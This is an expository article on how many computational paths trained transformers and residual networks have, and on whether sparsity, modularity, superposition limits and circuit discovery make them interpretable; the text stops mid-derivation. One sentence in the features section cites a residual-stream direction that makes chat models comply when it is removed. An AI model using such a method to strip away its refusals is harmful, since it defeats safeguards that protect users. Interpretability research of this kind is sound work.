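# Sparsity, modularity and the number of computational paths in trained transformers

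## What a computational path is and how many a transformer has

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all current language models are transformers. Training sets the values of a transformer's parameters (about 124 million in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and far more in current systems), but it does not reveal what those parameters compute. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability examine a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out how these produce the output.

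A computational path is a route that information can take from a transformer's input to its output. Each layer contains several components that the information can pass through, and a bypass that lets it skip the layer unchanged. Choosing one of these options at every layer determines a path. In some simple transformers, the output is exactly the sum of the contributions from each path, so a person who understood every path would understand the network. But the number of paths multiplies with every added layer, and by one reasonable count even GPT-2 small has close to 10¹⁷. Training might leave most of these paths unused or arrange them in some orderly way, so research on sparsity and modularity bears on whether the number of paths is a fair measure of how hard a trained network is to understand.

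### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. At each position in a text, the model outputs one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every later component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is, at any depth, the sum of the embedding and everything earlier components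 have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits.

Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, and each head has two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and produces a set of weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The OV part (for "output" and "value") is a matrix that determines what the head copies from the positions with high weight. For example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads in GPT-2 small that, at the final word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", place more than half of their attention on "Mary". Their OV parts then raise the logit of whatever name the heads attend to.

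The other component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get the inputs of a few thousand neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to the width of the stream. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A normalisation step before each component rescales the stream. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations because most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices, leaving a scaling factor that varies with the input.

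### Path expansion in one and two layers

The cleanest case is a transformer with attention heads and no MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues work through it from the smallest model upwards. Write t for the text, as a matrix with one column per token position, E for the embedding matrix and U for the unembedding matrix. A model with no layers at all computes

logits = U E t

and can only predict the next token from the present one. It can learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

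Now add one layer of heads. Head i multiplies the vector at every position by its OV matrix, Mᵢ, and mixes the results across positions according to its attention pattern, Aᵢ. Its output is therefore Mᵢ E t Aᵢ, where matrices to the left of t act on the vector at each position and matrices to the right move information between positions. The residual stream holds the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads, so

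logits = U E t + Σᵢ U Mᵢ E t Aᵢ

The first term is the direct path, in which the token's embedding passes directly through the residual stream to the output. Every other term is a single-head path. Because Aᵢ depends nonlinearly on the text through the QK part, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second holds them fixed at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the separate terms add up exactly.

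With a second layer, the heads take their input from a stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. Let i stand for heads in the first layer and j for heads in the second, and call the stream after each layer x₁ and x₂:

x₁ = E t + Σᵢ Mᵢ E t Aᵢ

x₂ = x₁ + Σⱼ Mⱼ x₁ Aⱼ

Substituting the first line into the second and multiplying by U gives

logits = U E t + Σᵢ U Mᵢ E t Aᵢ + Σⱼ U Mⱼ E t Aⱼ + Σⱼ Σᵢ U Mⱼ Mᵢ E t Aᵢ Aⱼ

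The expansion still contains the direct path and the single-head paths, now with heads from both layers. It also has a new double sum, in which each term describes information that a first-layer head moves and a second-layer head then moves again. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, each the product of the two heads' matrices. For instance, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair fetches information from two tokens back. With 12 heads in each layer, the expansion has 1 direct term, 24 single-head terms and 144 two-head terms. The total is 169, or 13², because at each layer a path either goes through one of 12 heads or skips them all.

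Writing a network's output this way, as a sum with one term for each path, is called path expansion. A single term can still be large. The matrix U Mᵢ E gives the change in every token's logit when head i attends to any given token, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides the routes by which earlier heads influence later patterns. Elhage and colleagues' best-known finding, the induction head, depends on such a route. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the present token is "A", the head raises the logit of "B". It can do so because a first-layer head has already added to each position a record of the token before it, and the induction head's QK part matches the present token against those records. In the equation above, the first-layer head's contribution to this matching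 sits inside Aⱼ and has no term of its own. The attention scores can be expanded too. Each score compares a query with a key. For a second-layer head in a model with 12 heads per layer, each of these vectors is a sum of 13 terms, so the score expands into 169 terms, not counting those for what the head copies.

### The count for GPT-2 small

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas published the general formula some months before Elhage and colleagues' paper. In *Attention is not all you need* (2021), they showed that an attention network with L layers, H heads per layer and a skip connection around each layer has (L choose l) · Hˡ paths that go through exactly l heads. There are (L choose l) ways to choose the layers that the path does not skip, and H choices of head in each of those layers. Summing over all path lengths gives a total of (H + 1)ᴸ paths.

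GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Ignoring its MLPs, it has 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. One is the direct path, which goes through no heads, 144 go through a single head, and 9,504 go through two. Just over three quarters of the paths go through eleven or twelve heads.

Including the MLPs doubles the number of choices per layer. A path has 13 choices at the attention heads, and then it either goes through the MLP or skips it. That gives 26 choices per layer and 26¹² paths, about 9.5 × 10¹⁶. Paths can be divided further by treating each MLP neuron as a separate step. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream, which is the usual ratio.

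| What a path can pass through | Choices per layer | Paths in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 13 | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 26 | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Attention heads and single neurons | 39,949 | 1.7 × 10⁵⁵ |

These figures don't account for the token positions that information passes through. A head can take information from its own position or any earlier one, so a full description of a path would also give the position each head uses. On a fourteen-token prompt, a path through twelve heads that ends at the last token can cross the positions in about 5.2 million ways. Larger models have far higher counts at every level of detail. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads each, has more than 10²¹⁹ paths through heads and whole MLPs.

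The number of paths therefore depends heavily on what one chooses as a unit. The figure of 26¹² is a sensible reference point because it counts heads and MLPs, which the architecture defines, but the network's computation may be easier to describe in other units.

### Where the sum stops being exact

The figure 26¹² also needs care because it includes paths through MLPs. In the attention-only model, the output is the sum of the paths' contributions. This no longer holds when paths run through an MLP, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values, so the output can't be divided among the paths. For example, suppose a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If one path supplies 2 and another supplies −3, the neuron outputs 0. Treated separately, the paths would yield 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

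*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network of L blocks with bypasses expands into exactly 2ᴸ paths if every block is linear. For nonlinear blocks, it gives a similar expansion based on the idea behind a Taylor series, which approximates a curve by a polynomial around a chosen point. This expansion has 2ᴸ path terms plus a remainder, which in general does not vanish however many orders of the series are kept. The remainder can be small in practice. In some of the paper's experiments on language models, the sum of the paths pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's actual logits.

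Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive a similar expansion differently. They multiply each block's output by a small number and group the terms by how many blocks they involve. The number of terms grows as 2ⁿ for n blocks, which they call a combinatorial explosion. The term for two successive blocks is the derivative of the second block, taken at the network's input, applied to the output of the first, rather than the second block itself applied to that output. Terms for longer chains involve higher derivatives and are much harder to describe. They also point out that the paths share parameters and so are not independent.

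The figure 26¹² is therefore the number of routes through a wiring diagram, not the number of quantities that could be computed separately and added up. The smaller figure, 13¹², is the number of such quantities only for the attention part, on one text at a time, with the attention patterns held fixed.

### Terms for describing what a network uses

Most of the evidence on how trained networks use their paths comes in a vocabulary of a few technical terms.

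A *feature* is a direction or learned unit in a network's activations that represents a recognisable property of the input or output. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that changing the feature's strength should change the related behaviour. They cite a direction in the residual stream of chat models that makes a model refuse requests when added and comply when removed. They caution that finding one such direction does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

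*Superposition* is the storing of more features than there are dimensions. Three features can share a two-dimensional plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but activating one at full strength then registers as minus one half on each of the others. A network can tolerate this interference if the features are seldom active together. Superposition would clearly be useful in the residual stream, because many more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the ratio is already about 100 to one. Superposition would also explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons can come to respond in this mixed way even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

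A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network that accounts for some behaviour. Its nodes may be heads, MLPs, neurons or features (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026), and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one can reach the input of the other through the residual stream. For the "Mary and John" sentences, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (the match with the 26 choices per layer is a coincidence). GPT-2 small has far fewer edges than paths. With one node for each head and each MLP, plus one for the input and one for the output, it has 11,611 edges, which combine to form the 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths. In very small models the two numbers are close. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) applies path expansion to a two-layer transformer with MLPs, treating each attention layer as a single block, and obtains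 a graph with 15 edges and 16 paths.

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see what changes. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's usual average level, and they used averages instead. They took each head's mean output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that the head is passing on a name but removes which name it is. A third option is to insert the component's output from a single other input.

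*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a circuit or explanation matches what the original model does and how it does it. Researchers usually start with a score. Wang and colleagues measured how far the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the wrong one. This difference averages 3.56 in the full model, and ablating every head outside the circuit shifts the average by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance by this measure. A good score does not show that the circuit captures how the model works. Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone would reproduce the behaviour perfectly, but an explanation that mentioned only one would miss half of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues report a common two-part standard for faithfulness, under which the circuit must produce the behaviour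 on its own and removing the circuit must impair the behaviour.

Researchers use "sparse" to describe three different properties. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's parameters are zero. Activation sparsity means that few neurons or features are active on any one input. Circuit sparsity means that few of the connections between units matter for a behaviour. A network with very sparse weights also has sparse circuits, provided that the units are its neurons and the individual dimensions of its residual stream. Activation sparsity does not guarantee sparse circuits, because each feature could be active on only one token in a thousand and still, when active, affect every feature in later layers.

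Modularity is the division of a network into groups of units that have strong links within each group, weak links between groups, or separate functions. A matrix has low rank when it acts entirely or almost entirely along a few directions. For example, each head's OV matrix in GPT-2 small is 768 by 768, but everything it copies passes through only 64 dimensions.

### The question about trained networks

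The number of paths depends only on the architecture. GPT-2 small has 26¹² paths both at random initialization and after training. Training can change how much each path contributes and how the contributions relate. The question is whether a faithful account of a trained transformer requires examining a number of things that grows as fast as the number of paths, or far fewer.

The effective number of paths could be far smaller than the total because few paths matter. If a few thousand accounted for nearly all of the output, the remaining 10¹⁷ or so could be ignored with little error. Experiments that remove paths can test whether the remaining paths' contributions are that small.

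It could also be smaller because paths share parts. Each head in GPT-2 small lies on a thirteenth of all the paths, about 7 × 10¹⁵, and anything learned about that head applies to all of them. This reduction doesn't require sparsity, but the head must do something describable that stays the same from path to path.

Or the network might divide into pieces that people can read separately. Suppose that the 12 heads in each layer fell into two groups of six, with no information passing between the groups. The attention-only count would drop from 2.3 × 10¹³ to about 2.8 × 10¹⁰, because no path could combine heads from both groups and the total would be the sum of the two groups' counts. Real networks are not built with such complete separations, so whether people can read the pieces separately depends on how weak the links between groups are and whether it is safe to ignore them.

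Any of these could hold for a single prompt or one narrow task without holding for the whole network. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads account for most of one behaviour on sentences from 15 templates. A different task may use other heads, along with paths that are inactive on the "Mary and John" sentences.

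## Why the number of paths need not equal the work of interpretation

### Paths share their parts

A plain network with no attention and no bypasses might have eleven layers of 1,000 neurons, with every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer. Ten weight matrices link the layers, each with a million entries, so the network has 10⁷ weights. A path from a given input neuron passes through one of 1,000 neurons at each of ten steps, so there are 10³⁰ paths from that neuron. Each weight beyond the first matrix lies on 10²⁴ of them.

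Leave nonlinearities aside for the moment. The strength of a path is then the product of its ten weights, and the effect of one neuron on another is the sum of the strengths of all paths between them. Matrix multiplication computes this sum without listing the paths. If W₁ and W₂ are the first two matrices, the entry of their product that links input neuron i to neuron k two layers later is

(W₂W₁)ₖᵢ = Σⱼ (W₂)ₖⱼ (W₁)ⱼᵢ

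with one term for each of the 1,000 two-step paths between the two neurons. Multiplying by W₃ extends every path by a step, and so on. The total effect of one input neuron on all the outputs takes about 10⁷ multiplications, roughly one for each weight.

The same method works on any graph whose links all run forward. Let A be a matrix whose entry in row j and column i is the strength of the direct link from node i to node j, or zero if there is none. The entries of A² then sum over all two-link paths, those of A³ over all three-link paths, and

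B = A + A² + A³ + …

sums over all paths of every length. Because links only run forward, no path has more than some number L of links, and every power of A beyond the L-th is zero. Now multiply I − A by I + A + A² + … + Aᴸ, where I is the identity matrix. All the terms in between cancel, which leaves I − Aᴸ⁺¹, and that is just I. The second factor is therefore the inverse of the first, and

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

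If three nodes have links of strength a from node 1 to node 2, b from 2 to 3 and c from 1 to 3, then the entry of B from node 1 to node 3 is c + ab. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula for B to prune graphs of a language model's features.

Summing over paths takes so little computation that it is also the practical way to count them. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) did this for several image-recognition networks in *Path-conditioned training*. They set every weight to one, so that each path had strength one, then ran the network once and added up the outputs to get the number of paths. ResNet-18, with 11.7 million parameters, has 2.24 × 10⁵³ paths. ResNet-50 has less than a fifth as many parameters as VGG-16, an older design without bypasses, but more than 10⁸¹ times as many paths. It is unlikely to be 10⁸¹ times harder to understand than VGG-16.

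However, summing over a network's paths does not explain how the network works. The network computes this sum every time it runs, and running it is not enough to understand it. If one path contributes 5 and another −5, the sum is zero, the same as if there were no connection. The sum also doesn't show what the neurons along the paths respond to, or why there are two paths.

In the example, describing the shared parts instead of every path cuts the number of descriptions from 10³⁰ to 10⁷, as long as each part does the same job on every path. A neuron that detects dates on some inputs and French verbs on others needs at least two descriptions. Even 10⁷ descriptions would be far too many for a person to read.

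### A few paths can carry most of the total

Paths also differ in strength. As a hypothetical example, suppose each path is formed by 20 two-way choices, where the strong option multiplies the path's strength by 0.9 and the weak option by 0.1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. Their strengths add up to one because 0.9 and 0.1 do, so each path's strength is its share of the total.

The strongest path takes the strong option every time and carries 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the total. The 20 paths that take the weak option once carry 27% between them, and the 190 that take it twice carry 29%. The 6,196 paths that take it at most four times make up 0.6% of all paths and carry 95.7% of the total.

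A common way to turn such a distribution into one number is to take its entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread, and ask how many equally strong paths would have the same entropy. Each choice has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325. The entropies of independent choices add, so the effective number of paths is e^(20 × 0.325), or about 670. (This is not the number that one would need to keep for near-complete coverage. The 670 strongest paths carry about 75% of the total.)

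The effective number is more than a thousand times smaller than the full count, but it still grows exponentially. Every extra choice multiplies it by about 1.38 instead of 2. How much this helps depends on how lopsided the choices are:

| Strengths of the two options | Effective paths, 20 choices | Effective paths, 40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | about 200,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
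| 0.9 and 0.1 | about 670 | about 440,000 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | about 3 | about 9 |

So concentration can make a network of fixed depth manageable, but it can't remove the exponential growth unless the choices become more lopsided as the network gets deeper. The example also understates the difficulty by assuming that choices are independent and all strengths are positive. In a real network, an early choice can change which later option is strong, and large contributions can cancel, leaving a remainder smaller than the discarded paths.

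There is some theory on when a sample of paths can stand in for the whole. Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues (2019), in *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling*, build on an argument by Barron and Klusowski for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They take the absolute strength of every path, divide by the total, V, and treat the results as probabilities. Sampling M paths from this distribution yields a network with at most LM nonzero weights, where L is the number of layers. For a network with one output and inputs between −1 and 1, the expected squared error is at most

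(V C L)² / M

where C is an entropy-based measure of the layers' effective width. The number of paths doesn't appear in the bound at all. V does, however, and it can be enormous. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, evaluated a different bound, on the error that a network makes on new data, which is also proportional to a total of this kind. For an ordinary ResNet-18, it was roughly 30 orders of magnitude too large to match the error seen in practice. With totals on that scale, the sampling result guarantees nothing useful for any number of paths that one could list.

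Whether language models concentrate their computation therefore has to be measured. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) treats such concentration as a precondition for circuit analysis, which assumes that a sparse subgraph performs most of the computation. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) gives this assumption some early support. It estimates which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's full output. Across a variety of models, a small subgraph, mostly of nodes in early layers, could reconstruct the head of the output distribution, meaning the tokens the model assigns the highest probability. But approximating the most likely tokens is easier than matching the whole distribution, and a subgraph with few nodes can still contain a great many paths.

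### Separate modules need separate readings

Suppose the 20 choices fall into four modules of five, and each module's contribution to the output depends only on its own five choices. Each module has 2⁵ = 32 possible settings, or 128 across the four modules. A person could examine those 128 settings and then work out the result of any of the 1,048,576 combinations by adding four numbers, even if none of the paths is weak.

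The saving depends on the modules not affecting each other. If the second module's contribution also depends on the first module's setting, a table for that pair needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. If the fourth module's contribution depends on the exact settings of all the others, its table alone needs 2²⁰ entries, so dividing the system into modules saves nothing.

Between these extremes, the work depends on how much information passes between modules. Suppose the modules form a chain in which each sends one of two possible signals to the next. The first module still needs 32 readings, and each of the other three needs 64, one for every combination of its own setting and the incoming signal. The total is 224, not much more than 128. So modules can interact and remain readable, as long as few distinct signals pass between them and someone knows what those signals are.

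All heads and MLPs in a transformer share one residual stream, so any narrow interfaces between modules must come from the learned weights. A signal that rarely crosses between modules may still matter a great deal when it does.

### How nonlinear layers change the count

All three arguments so far accept the exponential count and ask how much of it matters. One can also object to the count itself, since the exact split of L blocks into 2ᴸ paths that Chen and colleagues describe requires every block to be linear. Two blocks are enough to see what remains exact without that condition. Write x for the embedding and f and g for the two blocks. The final residual stream is

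x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

This is an exact sum of three terms. To get four paths, we would have to split the last term into a part that comes from x and a part that comes from f(x), and there is no unique way to do that when g is nonlinear.

The exact sum for L blocks has L + 1 terms, or 25 for GPT-2 small if attention layers and MLPs count as separate blocks. Having so few terms doesn't make interpretation easier, because each term depends on everything before it. But it does show that the exponential number comes from a further step, in which the analyst decides how to divide each nonlinear block's output.

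Chen and colleagues instead offer an approximate expansion, which leaves considerable freedom in that step. Their method assigns a weight to each path, and any nonnegative weights that sum to one give a valid rewriting of the network, though the remainder depends on the weights. They either weight the paths equally or choose weights that make the remainder small on a particular input. Splitting the terms further by polynomial degree would give more than 2ᴸ terms. They describe their expansions as ways to rewrite a network, not as strict approximations.

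Some path sums remain exact even in nonlinear networks. For ReLU networks, Gonon and colleagues write the output as a sum over every path through single neurons, with the input determining which paths are on. A path is on only if all the neurons along it are active. In the earlier example, where a neuron receives 2 from one path and −3 from another, the neuron is off, so both paths contribute zero and the sum is correct. The difficulty is now in explaining which paths are on, since whether the neuron is active depends on both paths together. Holding attention patterns fixed, as Elhage and colleagues do, involves the same trade-off, though Gonon and colleagues' framework doesn't cover attention.

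Chen and colleagues also tried to interpret a few short paths individually. In the language model OLMo-7B, a path through the third MLP promotes the suffix "-ing". In Llama-2-7B, two different MLPs promote that suffix, and one MLP in OLMo-7B promotes two unrelated endings. They then ablated several components whose roles they had identified this way, and the relevant logits fell every time. But the drops were small for attention heads, at 0.157 for a head associated with mathematical text and 0.0001 for one that completes phrases such as "into account". Chen and colleagues suspect that other parts of the model perform the same functions, and that their selection of paths was incomplete. So an individual path can be readable without being what the model mainly relies on.

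### How learning reweights attention paths

*Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct theoretical account of what training does to paths. Its model is a simplified transformer with L layers of H attention heads and no MLPs or bypasses, so a path is a choice of one head per layer, and there are Hᴸ paths. Each head computes its attention pattern directly from the raw input. The QK weights are fixed in advance, and the theory describes what the remaining weights learn.

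They derive exact equations for the network's average prediction when its width and the number of training examples both grow very large in a fixed ratio. The prediction depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, so that the network can infer the label of a new input from similar training examples. The kernel is a weighted sum over pairs of paths:

K(x, x′) = H⁻ᴸ Σ U(p, q) C(p, q; x, x′)

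Here p and q range over all paths, C compares what path p delivers from input x with what path q delivers from input x′, and U is the learned weight of the pair. When the network is infinitely wide relative to the number of examples, U is the same for every path paired with itself and zero for every other pair, so the task does not affect which paths matter. In networks of realistic width, the equation for U has a second term that aligns the kernel with the training labels. Learning then strengthens some paths, weakens others and also gives weight to pairs of different paths.

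In one experiment, a network with two layers of two heads had to classify noisy sequences by how often a hidden state switched. The researchers designed one of its four paths to solve the task, and that path alone reached about 94% accuracy. The other three had random attention and performed at chance. A narrow network learned to suppress two of these, which were harmful, but kept the third because combining it with the good path filtered out noise. A very wide network kept the weights on the four paths nearly equal and did worse than the good path alone.

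These results support the idea that training concentrates computation on useful paths. They also show that judging paths one at a time can mislead, since a path that was worthless alone improved the network in combination. Considering pairs means there are more quantities to interpret than there are paths. In a second experiment, on matching images, 16 paths gave 136 independent pair weights, but these followed a simple pattern in which paths mostly interacted with others that used the same first-layer head. The pattern held qualitatively in a network trained in the ordinary way. Removing the two lowest-scoring of the eight heads, a quarter of the parameters, barely reduced accuracy on the kind of images used in training. The theory does not cover MLPs, bypasses or the learning of attention patterns, so it is unclear whether full transformers behave this way.

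### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Even if a small circuit accounts for some behaviour of a network, someone has to find it. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144, which is far too many to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could always do better than exhaustive search. They studied MLPs, with single neurons as the units.

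Their central problem is to take a network, one input and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the network's output on that input when every other neuron is removed, or establish that no such circuit exists. They prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which is believed to be harder still. Fast algorithms can't even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Counting the circuits of a given kind is also intractable.

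The difficulty that Adolfi and colleagues prove remains even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. The number of paths grows very quickly with depth, but this difficulty doesn't depend on depth, and it comes instead from the number of possible combinations of neurons.

The proofs concern the worst case. They work by reduction, which here means building a network in which finding a small circuit would solve a problem already known to be hard. A method that always worked would have to work on these purpose-built networks, but gradient descent on text may never produce anything like them. The satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet software often solves large practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the one-input version of their problem can be translated into satisfiability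 and given to such software. The all-inputs version can't be translated as efficiently.

A researcher may also settle for a circuit that is not the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable for producing that output. Such a circuit can be found quickly, for example by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes and then putting the last one back. It may include many unnecessary neurons, which fits the experience of researchers whose automated methods return bloated circuits.

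Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the general problem easy, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite circuit-finding methods that give conflicting results, and circuits that match a model on test data but fail elsewhere. These failures show that current methods are unreliable. But a poor method can fail even on an easy problem, so the failures aren't evidence that the worst case is typical.

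### How much a network can compute in superposition

Finding circuits is also harder if the units are wrong, and superposition is a reason to expect neurons to be the wrong units. A layer of n neurons can represent exponentially many features in n if few are active at once. If the layer could also compute that many features, there might be nearly as many features to interpret as there are paths.

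Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove lower bounds on the size of a network that computes many features in superposition, at least for certain kinds of task. In their main task, the inputs are features that are either on or off, and each of m output features is the AND of two inputs. For almost all such functions, the parameters must total at least order m log m bits. With a fixed number of bits per parameter and a fixed number of square weight matrices, this requires at least order √(m log m) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most order n²/log n features. The bound still holds if the network is wrong on a constant fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half.

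The proof for error-free networks is a counting argument. If one architecture can compute many different functions, each function needs its own parameter setting, so there must be at least as many settings as functions. For example, if a network only has to rearrange 1,000 features into a given order, there are 1,000! possible orders, and distinguishing them takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits.

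Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, computing m ANDs with order √m · log m neurons when only a constant number of input features are active at once. In the simplest case, each output feature gets its own random set of neurons, and each of its two inputs, when on, adds 1 to every neuron in the set. Each neuron then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The sets overlap, which creates some noise, but later steps remove it by averaging and thresholding. Adler and Shavit report that the same scheme has since turned up in small networks trained by gradient descent.

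This both helps and hinders interpretation. A network can compute at most roughly as many features as it has parameters, which is far fewer than its number of paths. But this limit is still well above the number of neurons, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) takes the result to mean that models face strong pressure to use as few neurons as possible for their computation. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the weights that the network uses are products of larger matrices. Someone who saw only the products would find many features mixed together, but could read off one channel per output if given the larger matrices.

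The lower bound also limits how short a complete explanation can be. It holds however the parameters determine the outputs, so it covers any written explanation precise enough to reproduce the function. For most functions of this type, such an explanation needs at least m log m bits, whatever units it uses.

But a trained network may not compute one of those functions. The bound holds for almost all ways of pairing up inputs, and almost all of them are patternless. Moving each of 1,000 features along by one place is one of the 1,000! possible orders, yet one sentence describes it completely. Language has many regularities, so a model trained on it could well have learned functions with much shorter descriptions than the typical case. Adler and Shavit's tasks are also simpler than real computation because their features are only ever on or off, and the size of their construction grows exponentially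 with the number of features active at once.

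## Experiments that delete or isolate paths

Researchers can test how much a trained network relies on its paths by removing some of them and measuring how much worse the network performs. They tried this on image-recognition networks before they tried it on transformers.

### Deleting blocks from an image network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied networks whose blocks have bypasses like a transformer's in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. A path either goes through each block or skips it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Their main network had 110 layers, nearly all in 54 two-layer blocks, so it had 2⁵⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁶) paths.

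Veit and colleagues deleted one block at a time from a trained residual network, leaving the block's bypass in place, and did not retrain. Accuracy barely changed, except for a modest drop when the deleted block was one of the few that also shrink the image. In a 15-layer network without bypasses, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. The network without bypasses has only one path, which any deletion breaks, while the residual network keeps half of its paths when one block is deleted.

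As Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks, the error rose smoothly, from about 6% for the intact network to around 20% with ten blocks gone. With twenty gone, performance dropped severely. Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it creates paths that the network never had during training. Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined, so that removing a few does little harm.

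After losing ten blocks, the network still had 2⁴⁴ paths, or about 18 trillion. A network can tolerate deletions and still depend on a great many paths, so this robustness is not evidence of sparsity. For example, suppose that each of 54 blocks multiplies its input by 0.05 and adds the result to the stream. The output is then 1.05⁵⁴, or about 14, times the input, so the direct path supplies only 7% of it. By the entropy measure used earlier, the effective number of paths is about 31,000. Deleting one block removes half of the paths but lowers the output by less than 5%.

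Veit and colleagues also measured which path lengths matter during training. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights would affect the error. The gradient travels backwards along the same paths. To isolate a path through k blocks, they ran the network forwards as usual, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen blocks and through only the bypasses of the others. They did this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with k.

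Paths through about 27 blocks are the most common, but each carries very little gradient. Veit and colleagues multiplied the typical gradient at each path length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers). These make up 0.45% of all paths, or about 8 × 10¹³. They then trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, so that the typical path had 11 or 12 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

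So training does not need the long paths. The trained network's output may still depend on them, because a gradient only describes the response to small changes. The deletexperiments can't show whether it does, because deleting blocks removes paths of every length. When d of the n blocks are deleted, a path survives only if it uses none of them, so the surviving fraction of paths through x blocks is (n−d choose x) / (n choose x). After ten deletions, 34% of the 5-block paths remain, 8% of the 11-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths. The network that still classified about 80% of images correctly had therefore lost most of its short paths too.

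### Measuring how blocks interact

Running a network with some blocks deleted doesn't isolate the contribution of a path. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two smaller image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have 8 and 16 blocks and therefore 256 and 65,536 paths through blocks. (Counting paths through single neurons instead gives 2.24 × 10⁵³ for ResNet-18.) Each path corresponds to one way of switching blocks on and off, and Yan and colleagues ran every combination. If each run gave one path's contribution, the outputs would add up to the full network's output. For ResNet-18, the sum was about 79 times too large, and its top class matched the network's for only 0.6% of images.

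The sum is wrong because it counts the same effects repeatedly. A run with blocks f and g switched on includes everything that f does alone. Yan and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the effects of all smaller groups from the effect of each group. For two blocks and an input x, and leaving aside any later processing, the interaction between f and g is

[x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))] − [x + f(x)] − [x + g(x)] + x = g(x + f(x)) − g(x)

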